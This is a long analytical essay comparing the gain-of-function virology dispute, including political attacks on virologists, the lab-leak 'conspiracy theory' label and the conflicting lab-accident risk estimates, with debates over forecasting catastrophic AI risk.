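Philip Stewart, a former colleague of Munster's, thought that scientists were targets and that "if it hadn't been Vincent, it would have been someone else". Kim Hasenkrug, another former colleague, who had worked at the laboratory for 31 years, said the alleged lapses gave "ammunition" to people who wanted to stop the research and would create distrust even among those who had trusted it. Both could be right, since politicians may have been looking for a culprit and a paperwork offence made it easier to find one.

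In May the health department also halted federal funding for Ralph Baric, a coronavirus expert at the University of North Carolina, over an alleged "pattern of deception" in his dealings with the NIH. He denies wrongdoing. The American Society for Microbiology, which publishes the *Journal of Virology*, had asked for a process free of political influence and for publication of any findings (ASM, 2026). In August it joined two other societies in an editorial, *Protecting strength and integrity in virology*. In it, Bieniasz, Rice and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no evidence that Baric's studies had broken the rules of the time, and noted that the NIH had approved his work. This defends his experiments, but the department's allegation was about what he told the NIH. Outsiders cannot judge that allegation until the department publishes its evidence, which is the best reason for the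 societies' demand for publication.

Daszak's case fits the defenders' account less well. In May 2024 the Biden administration's Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) suspended him from federal funding and proposed to debar him, which would exclude him for longer. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2024) lists the NIH's rules for grant holders first among its grounds. Trump had singled Daszak out four years earlier, for reasons that may well have been political, but a Democratic administration had no obvious interest in proving Trump right.

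The cuts reached far beyond the disputed experiments. The department stopped an $82 million programme under which ten laboratories around the world studied emerging viruses. When Trump ordered a pause on dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, he was also proposing to cut the NIH's budget by 44%, and ASM's *Pausing Research Not a Path to Better Biosafety & Biosecurity* (2025) argued that the pause could not be separated from the proposed cut. That August the society objected to a plan for political appointees to review grants, saying that "Disease knows no politics" (ASM, 2025). A cut of that size, across all biomedical research, is hard to blame on either virologists' conduct or the lab-leak hypothesis, since most of the money had nothing to do with viruses.

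The society did not treat every restriction as an attack. It protested the July 2026 policy's use of "dangerous" for work that researchers had done within the rules (ASM, 2026), but its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the policy was a step towards holding the rest of the world to American standards (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

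### The "conspiracy theory" label

Critics accept much of this record but reply that scientists helped provoke the attacks. Bahry complained chiefly about early 2020. That February, a letter in *The Lancet* arranged by Daszak's organisation dismissed claims of a laboratory origin as "conspiracy theories". In March an article in *Nature Medicine* by Kristian Andersen and four others declared any laboratory-based scenario implausible, though the five had privately discussed their own suspicions of engineering. Journalists and fact-checkers took the same position, and Facebook for a time removed claims that the virus was man-made. In 2023 Goodrum and colleagues wrote that most virologists had been open-minded. Bahry thought this denial damaged trust again, because people remembered what had happened.

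Defenders have a partial answer. In *Can Science Help Resolve the Controversy on the Origins of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic?* (2021), Casadevall, Weiss and Imperiale admitted that in mid-2020 they too had thought a laboratory origin closer to a conspiracy theory than to a serious possibility. They explained that people then mostly meant a deliberately engineered virus, and that scientists became more open once the question was about a safety lapse. Some early claims were poor. A preprint reporting HIV-like insertions in the virus spread widely on Twitter in January 2020, and its authors withdrew it within three days. But the *Nature Medicine* article had ruled out accidents as well as engineering, so the explanation does not cover it.

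A letter published in *Science* in May 2021 is better evidence of open minds. It called both explanations viable and asked for an investigation. The signers included Chan, Relman, Baric and Worobey, who later became a leading advocate of the market origin.

The label probably contributed to the attack. It allowed politicians to present an ordinary scientific error as a cover-up, and the *Lancet* letter's undeclared interest made that easier to believe. The undeclared interest can't have started the attack on its own, since Trump cut off Daszak's funding before the public learned who had arranged the letter. Neither Bahry nor the virologists measured how much distrust each side caused.

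### What this would mean for AI

All of this evidence concerns biologists and other scientists, so applying it to AI is an inference. If the defenders are even partly right, good conduct will not keep people who study AI risk from becoming a party's target. Baric became one even though he had publicly asked for an investigation of both hypotheses. Conduct still matters, because it affects how much of an accusation outsiders will believe. An AI researcher who calls a rival's worry a conspiracy theory before the facts are in takes the same risk the virologists took in 2020.

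One important difference is that the virologists under attack were mostly defending their own research, whereas people who warn about AI are closer to Lipsitch or Chan, who warned about other people's laboratories. After an AI disaster, the public might be angry at the developers first. But many AI risk researchers work for those companies, and they could be accused of both exaggerating the danger and causing it.

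Such researchers would need defenders, but defenders did not save the virologists, who had 156 signatories and three learned societies on their side. Those defenders came mainly from the same profession, and many depended on the same grants, so a sceptical politician could dismiss them as having a stake in the outcome. Support from outside the field, and from both parties, would be harder to dismiss, and it would be easier to win before an accident than after one. Evidence that neither party could dismiss would also help. In the origin dispute, the missing records are in China, beyond the reach of either party. Many records of AI incidents belong to American companies, and the compulsory reporting that Borelli proposes could make them available before a disaster.

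## The view that guesses about catastrophe should not set policy

During the pause in funding for gain-of-function research, the US government paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, for an independent estimate of the danger. The firm finished its 1,021-page analysis in 2016, but when funding resumed a year later, scientists still disagreed about whether the experiments were worth the risk. Some specialists in risk think this was predictable. In their view, nobody could check the numbers the two camps were arguing over, and numbers could not have settled the questions that divided them anyway. Two computer scientists have since made a similar case about AI.

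### Why the official assessment settled so little

While the government was still planning the study, Rozell (2015), in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*, predicted that it would not produce a consensus. Rozell, a researcher at Stony Brook University, observed that the two sides disagreed even about what counted as evidence. Fouchier set aside the recent lapses at government laboratories because they had infected nobody, or had not involved an engineered bird flu virus or a laboratory like his. His critics counted them because his low estimate of the risk depended on the kind of safety procedures that had just failed. The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. Both accepted that nobody could yet predict a virus's behaviour from its genes, but critics concluded that the experiments had little practical use, while defenders saw a reason to do more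 of them. Rozell wrote that where data are sparse and values differ, putting a number on a subjective quantity "only engenders suspicion".

Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University and a past president of the Society for Risk Analysis, advised the government's biosecurity board on the assessment. In Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*, he said Gryphon had done a "conscientious job" but called the result "essentially unauditable" because the models were so complex and the report so long. One model included the volume of air that a typical duck breathes each minute. Rocco Casagrande, a co-founder of Gryphon and an author of the report, accepts much of this. He thought the data on human error were too limited to estimate the absolute risk reliably, and he now wonders whether a two-page report would have been better. He said readers of the long report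 could find support in it for whatever they already believed.

Casagrande still thinks the report helped show which experiments were riskier. Such comparisons can still be useful when errors make an absolute figure unreliable. Even if nobody knows how often workers break a safety rule, the same rate applies to both experiments being compared, so much of the error cancels out.

Fischhoff also raised an objection that a shorter report would not have met. At the National Academies workshop, he said that the terms of any analysis favour some interests over others. For example, counting deaths treats the old and the young alike, whereas counting lost years of life gives more weight to the young. He also recalled a 1975 official study of nuclear power accidents. Its reviewers could not tell whether its estimated probability of a reactor core melting was too high or too low. They were certain only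 that the study understated the uncertainty, and they could not say by how much.

Neither man wanted to abandon risk analysis. Fischhoff advised the NIH to use it to design safer research, and said that anyone who expected a contractor's study to settle what the country should do was "just deluding themselves". Rozell wanted researchers to remove hazards where they could, instead of relying on procedures to contain them. After the 2014 anthrax lapse, the CDC's own review found that staff could have used a harmless strain. Kawaoka, who led one of the ferret studies, agreed that less dangerous viruses would do for some research. Removing hazards is probably the most useful remedy either critic offered, because it lowers the risk no matter how large the risk is. It does not help with experiments that have no safe substitute, and defenders of the ferret studies said theirs had none.

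This view explains the experts' disagreement better than the public's, since the political fight after 2020 had little to do with estimates of accident rates. But the numbers may have done some harm to trust. Rozell told Undark that the review process after the pause looked much like the one before it, and wondered whether the assessment had been a "fig leaf" for a decision officials had already made.

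### Benefits that nobody can price

Fouchier said he would rather have no numbers than ridiculous ones. Lipsitch replied at the National Academies workshop that anyone with better information should supply better figures, and Fouchier soon published his own, which were far lower. He evidently objected more to Lipsitch's numbers than to numbers in general.

Casadevall, Howard and Imperiale made a more principled objection, that gains in knowledge must count even though nobody can quantify them. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018) later turned this into a rule in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*. They proposed that the importance of the scientific question should determine how much risk is acceptable, because nobody can measure the value of research while it is going on and estimates of its risk diverge widely. A need to know whether a particular wild virus could spread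 among mammals might justify a gain-of-function experiment. Giving HIV a new means of transmission would not be justified, because it would answer no important medical question.

Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale (2023) added historical support in *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments*. Experiments of this general type helped to establish that genes are made of DNA and that certain genes play a role in cancer. These examples show the value of the method, but they are little evidence of the value of making a pandemic pathogen.

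Lipsitch had a good answer to the argument that research can bring unforeseen benefits. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) pointed out that money spent on a dangerous experiment is no longer available for a safer one, which may also lead to unforeseen discoveries. Unforeseen benefits are therefore a reason to do science, but not a reason to prefer dangerous experiments. Imperiale and Casadevall's rule also depends on the estimates it was meant to replace, because a reviewer who decides that a question justifies a certain level of risk still needs a rough idea of whether the experiment exceeds it.

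### The same objection to AI forecasts

In *Apocalyptomania*, the philosopher Howard makes a related argument about AI. He objects to treating human extinction as an infinite loss, because anyone who does so must reject a technology however small the danger and however great the benefits. Every innovation carries some tiny chance of an unimagined disaster, so the same reasoning would forbid all innovation. He refers readers to his editorial on gain-of-function research for more on this error.

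In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) start from the principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They argue that a policymaker who acts on a forecast of extinction must therefore be able to explain where the number came from. They consider the ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic and conclude that none works for extinction caused by AI.

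Most estimates of risk rest on past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Forecasters of AI risk have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent system and whether people would lose control of it.

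A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Physicists can estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technical progress and government responses, and no comparable theory exists for either.

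That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record cannot reveal a tendency to exaggerate rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, except that the second never gives a figure below 1%. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second forecaster errs on only about one question in a hundred, and those errors lower the score slightly on average, so luck affects the two scores far more than the difference in skill does. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored higher.

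These figures are less damaging than they look, because they assume a test made up mostly of ordinary events. A test made up only of rare events could be much shorter. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. The forecast implies that about three of them will happen, but almost certainly none will. Such a test can therefore catch a forecaster who habitually exaggerates rare events. It cannot show whether skill in forecasting, say, bridge collapses carries over to superintelligent AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt on that point is justified.

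The forecasts give more reason for doubt. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake. Few changed their minds, and a high estimate among the AI experts was still at least 100 times a low estimate among the forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who already fear AI are more likely to study the subject, and partly because giving a high figure has become a way to show commitment to the cause. They set aside reasons why forecasts might be too low because they think people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof.

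Narayanan and Kapoor would have forecasters work on questions with checkable answers, such as how well AI performs realistic tasks or how it affects jobs. They think governments should choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also think governments should not restrict AI development, because restrictions would probably increase the risk.

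The last claim is hard to reconcile with the rest. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published it, pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. He accepted that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

Better evidence might do more to narrow the dispute over AI than it did in virology. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what, and less in their values. Yann LeCun thinks the danger is overstated and Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligent system is impossible, but both regard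 extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. But one podcast's guests are not a representative sample, and two people who agree that extinction is unacceptable may still disagree about how much to give up to avoid a small chance of it.

### What a government can do with a poor estimate

A government that declines to estimate a risk still has to decide whether the activity may go ahead. If it allows the activity, it is treating the risk as small enough to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that freedom is the default. According to Selgelid, Lipsitch and his co-authors started from the opposite default in the dispute over viruses, regarding the experiments as unjustified unless an objective, quantitative analysis showed otherwise. When the evidence is poor, the side with the burden of proof loses, so the outcome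 depends largely on which default is chosen.

Placing that burden on virologists was easier than placing it on AI companies would be. Virologists were asking for public money, and nobody has a right to a grant. AI companies mostly spend private money, and limiting the models they release would also restrict the people who use them. But the consent argument applies to both.

Lipsitch wanted numbers from impartial assessors, but he did not claim that the numbers would be exact. He and Inglesby offered their own calculation as a wide range for others to challenge, and gave reasons why it might be too high or too low. Fouchier assumed that his laboratory's extra precautions made it ten times safer than a standard one. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called that factor arbitrary and left the correct adjustment to impartial assessors.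 Gryphon's experience suggests that impartiality is not enough, since outsiders could not check its work either.

The same reply drew on an argument by Toby Ord and others about very small probabilities. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation is wrong and the real figure is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Doubts about method therefore weaken the lowest estimates most.

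A range of estimates can be useful even when it is very wide. Suppose a research programme could start a pandemic that would kill 10 million people, and estimates of the yearly chance run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a factor of 100. The programme would then kill an average of between 100 and 10,000 people a year. Suppose the government will spend up to $1 million to prevent a death. The table applies these invented figures to some possible measures.

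| Measure | Yearly cost | Cost per death prevented if the risk is low | Cost per death prevented if the risk is high | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safeguard that halves the risk | $10 million | $200,000 | $2,000 | Adopt |
| Closing the programme and losing its benefits | $1 billion | $10 million | $100,000 | Depends on the true risk |
| An inspection system that halves the risk | $50 billion | $1 billion | $10 million | Reject |

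The government can adopt the safeguard and reject the inspection system without knowing which estimate in the range is correct. It needs a better estimate only to decide about closure. Charles Haas of Drexel University made a similar point about the Gryphon study at the National Academies' second symposium in 2016. He said that even poor data might have helped bound the risk, but that nobody had established what level was acceptable.

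Rozell noted, however, that a 0.1% chance of 999 deaths is ethically different from a 99.9% chance of one death, even though the average toll is the same. Someone who thinks a single catastrophe is worse than the same number of scattered deaths would have even more reason to buy the safeguard, and might reconsider the inspection system. The table also depends on knowing how much each measure would reduce the risk. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor observed that policymakers need to know what an intervention would change, which they cannot learn from a probability of doom alone.

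The method is less helpful for human extinction because the loss is so large. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what difference it makes whether policymakers put the risk at 1% or 0.01%. With 8 billion people alive, even a 0.01% risk means an expected 800,000 deaths. At $1 million per death prevented, that would justify spending $800 billion to remove the risk. A range with 0.01% at the bottom therefore rules out very few precautions, and the dispute becomes whether the range should go lower. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid that dispute by asking for policies that help even if the risk is negligible. But their test would reject any measure that is useful only against catastrophe, including the cheap safeguard in the table. If the yearly chance of a pandemic were one in a billion, that safeguard would cost $2 billion for each death prevented. Insisting on their test assumes there is a serious possibility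 that the risk is negligible, which is itself a judgement about the probability.

Compulsory accident reporting passes their test and Englander's because it would help prevent ordinary harm even if catastrophe were very unlikely. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the CDC to tabulate laboratory incidents by biosafety level, so that analysts would no longer have to guess the rate in the relevant laboratories. The reporting that Borelli proposes for AI companies could likewise show how often their systems get past the limits set for them, but not how likely such a failure is to end in extinction. People would still have to rely on judgement to estimate that.

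## How likely is a catastrophic accident? The estimates in biology and in AI

Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby published an estimate of the danger from altered flu viruses in December 2014. Six weeks later, Ron Fouchier published one for his own laboratory that was tens of millions of times lower, although both started from the same American accident records. Most of the difference comes from how Fouchier multiplied small probabilities together. AI disaster forecasters also have to combine small probabilities, and until 2026 they had almost no accidents to start from.

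### Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years

Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied three numbers: how often laboratory workers catch what they handle, how likely one infected worker would be to set off a pandemic, and how many people the pandemic would kill. For the first, they used reports to the CDC from laboratories registered to handle "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most closely. Between 2004 and 2010, those laboratories reported four infections among BSL-3 workers in 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year is one laboratory-year), a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year.

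For the second number, one simulation of a worker infected with a transmissible flu virus gave a 10% to 20% chance of uncontrolled spread, and simpler models gave 5% to 60%. Multiplying 0.2% by the wider range gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance that a given laboratory will start a pandemic in a given year.

Past flu pandemics infected between 24% and 38% of the world's population. Nobody knows how lethal an altered strain would be, so Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed it would kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. The upper figure is roughly the death rate among known H5N1 patients. In a population of 7 billion, this gives 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths, according to their 2015 correction. Multiplying by the chance that a laboratory-year causes a pandemic gives an average of 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. Almost every laboratory-year would cause no deaths, so the average comes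 from rare pandemics that would kill millions.

The top of that range is 800 times the bottom, mostly because of the 60-fold uncertainty about lethality. Lipsitch and Inglesby entered the accident rate as a single figure, so it adds nothing to the spread. It should have been a range too, because four events are so few that chance alone would allow a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5%.

The choice of accident record matters even more. Lipsitch and Inglesby also cited the BSL-3 laboratories run by Fauci's institute, where workers had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours between 1982 and 2003, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. At that rate, a laboratory with four full-time workers would have an infection rate of nearly 4% a year, about 20 times the figure from the CDC reports.

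They said their result might be too high because most experiments of this kind take place in laboratories with more than the standard BSL-3 precautions, vaccines and drugs might stop an infection, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. They also said it might be too low. The 2,044 laboratory-years included work at BSL-2 and BSL-4, because nobody had published a separate total for BSL-3, so the true BSL-3 rate must be higher. Other countries may also have weaker standards than the United States.

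### How Fouchier reached 33 billion years

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier objected that past averages ignore the precautions in a purpose-built facility like his at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. He also noted that none of the infections reported to the CDC in those years involved a virus. Because people had access to the registered laboratories for a total of about 70,000 person-years, he took the rate of viral infection to be below one per 70,000 person-years, then reduced it for each precaution in turn. He did the same for the chance that an infected worker would pass the virus on.

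| Step | Reduction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No viral infection in 70,000 person-years | Starting point | Under 1.4 infections per 100,000 person-years |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training, working in pairs | 10-fold, assumed | Under 1.4 per million |
| Vaccinating staff | 65% effective | Under 5 per 10 million |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 80% effective | Under 1 per 10 million |
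| Chance that an infected worker passes the virus on | Starting point | 5% to 60% |
| Less virus shed by a vaccinated, treated worker | 100-fold, assumed | 0.05% to 0.6% |
| Quarantine, cutting contacts from about 100 to one or none | 100-fold | 0.0005% to 0.006% |
| A virus that spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2-fold | 0.00025% to 0.003% |

Ten people had access to the facility, so Fouchier expected an infection there less than once in a million years. Multiplying by the last figure in the table, he expected an infection that spread to someone else "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years". (The yearly chance for the whole facility is thus below 3 in 100 billion. Undark gave a figure ten times smaller, which is the chance per person.)

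The two results differ by a factor of 30 to 40 million. About 14 of that comes from differences other than precautions, because Fouchier replaced four infections with fewer than one and counted a team of ten, whereas the average registered laboratory had about 34 people with access. The precautions against infection contribute a factor of about 140, and those against spread a factor of 20,000. Fouchier wrote that he was assuming two of these reductions, a tenfold one for containment and a hundredfold one for shedding. Without those two, the results would still differ by a factor of about 40,000.

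The larger problem is that multiplying the reductions is correct only if each precaution works equally well when the others have failed. If one exposure in 20 goes unnoticed, that worker gets neither an antiviral drug nor quarantine, so both measures fail together. Fouchier's factors for the two, 5 and 100, multiply to 500, but the real reduction in this example would be about 19, because the unnoticed exposures would account for nearly all the remaining risk.

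Some exposures probably go unnoticed. In their reply, Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a review that found no direct cause for most laboratory-acquired infections. They also cited three recent lapses at the CDC, involving anthrax, Ebola and bird flu. In each, staff moved dangerous material out of a BSL-3 laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless or uncontaminated. Even the best safety cabinets in the first laboratory could not protect people in the second, who had no reason to be vaccinated or to watch for symptoms.

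They also had statistical objections. The usual 95% upper limit on the rate of an event nobody has observed is three divided by the number of observations, so with no infections in 70,000 person-years, the true rate could be up to three times the one Fouchier started from. He had also excluded bacterial infections from the count but kept the time spent working with bacteria in the person-years. Many workers in the CDC's records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so Fouchier counted that benefit twice when he lowered his estimate to account for vaccines and drugs. From clinical data, they estimated that a vaccine and antiviral together reduce shedding by a factor of 5 to 8, whereas Fouchier had assumed 100.

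The two papers also estimate different events. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance of a pandemic from an average American laboratory. Fouchier estimated the chance, in one facility, of an infection that passed to at least one other person. The difference in outcomes cannot explain why his figure is lower, because a single onward infection is more likely than a pandemic, so his figure for a pandemic would have to be lower still. But part of the disagreement was unnecessary, because a specialised laboratory with an experienced team is probably safer than the average, as Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted.

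Fouchier made his last reduction to the risk estimate because he doubted that viruses adapted to ferrets would spread well among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that, if he was right, this would undermine the benefits of the experiments more than it would lower the risks. If a quarter of the strains made in ferret experiments were dangerous to humans and the rest were weak, the risk would fall to a quarter of the first estimate, a level they still considered exceptionally high. But health officials who used the experiments to decide which wild viruses to target would pick a weak one three times out of four.

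Fouchier's argument from history was stronger. He wrote that nobody had recorded a laboratory-acquired infection in a decade of transmission studies, while natural flu pandemics had arrived about every 30 years, so the next pandemic was far likelier to come from nature. That comparison is fair for a single laboratory, but it does not establish a rate as low as one in 33 billion years. A few laboratories would usually go a decade without an infection even if the rate were one in several hundred years.

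### Thirty laboratories for ten years

Lynn Klotz, a physical biochemist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, thought readers could learn very little from the phrase "once in a million years." In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Klotz pointed out that an event with that average interval has a 63% chance of happening within a million years, and that policymakers should care about the combined risk from all the laboratories doing the work, over all the years they would do it. If each laboratory has a yearly probability P of an infection that escapes, the probability of at least one escape from n laboratories in y years is 1 − (1 − P)^(ny).

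Klotz calculated the chance of at least one escaped infection from 30 laboratories over ten years. At the CDC rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year, the chance is 45%. At a tenth of that rate, his guess for a laboratory with rigorous precautions, it is 5.8%. At Fouchier's rate of one in a million, it is 0.03%. Klotz then assumed that one escaped infection in ten would start a pandemic and that the pandemic would kill 140 million people. Even at Fouchier's rate, the expected toll was 14 deaths a year for each laboratory. Klotz wrote that no ethics board would approve an experiment on people with that expected toll.

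The same calculation with the CDC rate would give about 21,000 deaths a year for each laboratory. The infection rate greatly changes the estimate, but anyone who accepted Klotz's other two assumptions would find the result worrying at any of his three rates. The dispute therefore shifted to those assumptions.

Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, rejected Klotz's estimates. He objected that Klotz had given no reason for putting the chance of spread at one in ten, when Fouchier had argued for less than one in 100,000, and that no documented flu pandemic had killed on the scale Klotz imagined. Fouchier also knew of just over a handful of laboratories doing this work, all with strict precautions. With six laboratories instead of 30, Klotz's formula gives an 11% chance of an escaped infection over ten years at the CDC rate and 1.2% at a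 tenth of that rate.

In the exchange, Fouchier conceded that his tenfold factor was an assumption needing further analysis, that vaccines are not always available, and that no biosafety measure can stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. He did not revise his estimate, however. Klotz did not withdraw his own estimate, and he complained in comments to the government's biosecurity board that Fouchier had never addressed Klotz's calculation of deaths (Klotz (2015), in *Detailed response to Fouchier's criticism of my mBio comments*).

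### The Gryphon assessment

Gryphon Scientific's study for the government should have settled at least the infection rate. The NIH paid $1.1 million for it, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* (2015). Gryphon modelled how a worker could be exposed, the chance that one infection would start a local outbreak, the chance that the outbreak would escape control, and how many people would die. It ran the models many times with different inputs to see how much the results varied.

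The final report of 2016 estimated that an accidental infection would occur in an American flu or coronavirus laboratory once every 3 to 8.5 years, with about a 1 in 250 chance of leading to a pandemic. That implies one pandemic roughly every 750 to 2,100 years. Undark called the report's estimates perhaps the most authoritative available.

The 2015 draft shows how thin the evidence for the first figure was. Gryphon knew of no infection in about 100 laboratories, most of them working on seasonal flu, over 20 years. To get an absolute number, its analysts assumed that three had occurred without their knowledge. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, quoted this passage and doubted that there had been so few. A worker with a mild case of flu may have no symptoms or may think they caught it from a relative, and a laboratory has little incentive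 to investigate.

Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is 0.15% per laboratory per year, close to the rate that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. The two estimates differ on what happens after an infection.

| Estimate | Infections per laboratory-year | Chance that an infection spreads | Result per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, American laboratories | 1 in 500 | 5% to 60% | Pandemic: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
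| Gryphon's draft, mostly seasonal flu laboratories | 1 in 670 | 0.4% | Pandemic: about 1 in 170,000 |
| Fouchier, his own facility | Under 1 in 1 million | 0.00025% to 0.003% | Infection passed on: under 1 in 33 billion |

Gryphon's 0.4% is the product of a 2% chance that an infected worker starts a local outbreak and a 20% chance that the outbreak becomes a pandemic. Klotz argued that one infected researcher could seed a pandemic directly, so the 2% step is unnecessary, and removing it would raise the result 50-fold. He applied Gryphon's numbers to altered bird flu in a laboratory with the precautions used for SARS. With a fatality rate of 5%, he calculated 16 expected deaths per laboratory-year, or 820 without the 2% step. The figure of 16 is close to the one he had obtained from Fouchier's infection rate, but the two calculations use different assumptions, and their agreement is a coincidence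 that confirms neither.

Gryphon's analysts trusted their comparisons more than their absolute figures. They found, for example, that work with the SARS virus at BSL-3 was about 0.03 times as likely to infect someone as work with seasonal flu at BSL-2. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, the slides that summarised the study, Casagrande (2016) warned that nobody can translate a virus's greater spread among ferrets into a particular rate of spread in human cities. Fouchier's final twofold reduction therefore has no support, and Lipsitch and Inglesby cannot know whether their 5% to 60% applies to an altered strain. Casagrande also noted that a theft that secretly infected a member of the public would need to happen only once in 50 to 200 years to match the risk from accidents. None of the figures in the table includes theft.

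Ritterson and Casagrande later wrote in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that human error dominates the risk. In their models, a person was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet they found only one set of measurements of human error from biological workplaces, a survey of veterinary technicians who had been bitten, so they had to borrow most of their rates from aerospace and nuclear power. *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) criticized Fouchier's case for his laboratory for relying mainly on equipment. People had caused 86 of 128 laboratory incidents reported to the NIH, about two-thirds (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists).

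### Where the biological estimates stand

A decade of further work has not narrowed the range of estimates much. Klotz told Undark that his 2012 estimate, a 50% chance of an escape within five and a half years, was out of date. He had since calculated a 2.37% chance that laboratories like Fouchier's would start a pandemic over five years, or about one in 200 a year for the group. That is still several times Gryphon's figure for all American flu and coronavirus laboratories.

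The most recent broad review is in a 2025 World Bank volume. In *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, Williams, Lewis and colleagues survey several estimates and call them all "extremely tentative". Analysts counting past events have found, for example, 1.73 accidental or deliberate exposures to a pathogen a year. Such a count depends on which events qualify, and on whether several releases from one source on the same day are one event or many. It is also a poor guide to pandemic risk, which comes from the unusual laboratory-acquired infections that spread to other people.

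The record is also biased toward accidents of moderate severity, like the nine SARS cases in 2004 that began with a researcher and a postgraduate student. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that infects nobody may go unnoticed, while a large outbreak is hard to trace to the failure that caused it, and the people responsible have a strong motive to conceal that failure.

Two pandemics, the 1977 flu and COVID-19, might belong in the record of accidents. The 1977 flu involved a strain from the 1950s, and the leading explanations are a laboratory accident and an escape from a vaccine trial. According to Virology Blog, which defended the ferret work, the virus probably came from a laboratory, but there was no evidence of an accident. On COVID-19, Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which most experts favoured a natural origin, but about a fifth thought another origin was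 more likely than not.

Counting neither of the suspected pandemics gives a record of no research-related pandemics, while counting both gives two in about 50 years, a rate at least 30 times higher than Gryphon's estimate for the United States. Neither count is safe to use as a rate, since the second includes events because people suspected them, and neither pandemic is known to have come from an American laboratory or an experiment like Fouchier's. But if even one of these suspicions proved right, it would cast serious doubt on a model that expects one pandemic in 750 years or more. Whether COVID-19 came from research is the most informative single fact about the accident rate, and it remains unresolved.

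### Asking people about AI

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, according to Williams and colleagues, forecasters of biological risk mostly started from the rate of comparable past events and adjusted for gaps in the data and expected changes in technology. There has been no AI catastrophe from which to calculate such a rate, so almost every published estimate of its likelihood comes from asking people what they think.

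*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents asked for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power gave a median answer of 5%. Others, asked for the chance of the same outcome specifically from human inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%. An outcome can't be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined, so at least one of these medians does not measure a settled belief. Most researchers had probably never worked out a figure before taking the survey.

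Few participants in the tournament changed their minds after months of argument. Superforecasters, people chosen for their record of predicting political events, put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 2%, while AI experts put it at 12%. The two groups put the chance of extinction from AI at about 0.4% and 3%, respectively.

The same tournament asked about a catastrophe from engineered pathogens. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and biosecurity experts at 3%. The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of three for pathogens and about six for AI. A shared record of past events may explain the smaller gap, but two subjects are too few to rule out other explanations. Comparing these percentages with the laboratory estimates requires care, because most of the pandemics that Lipsitch and Inglesby considered would kill far fewer than a tenth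 of humanity, and the tournament's question covered attacks as well as accidents.

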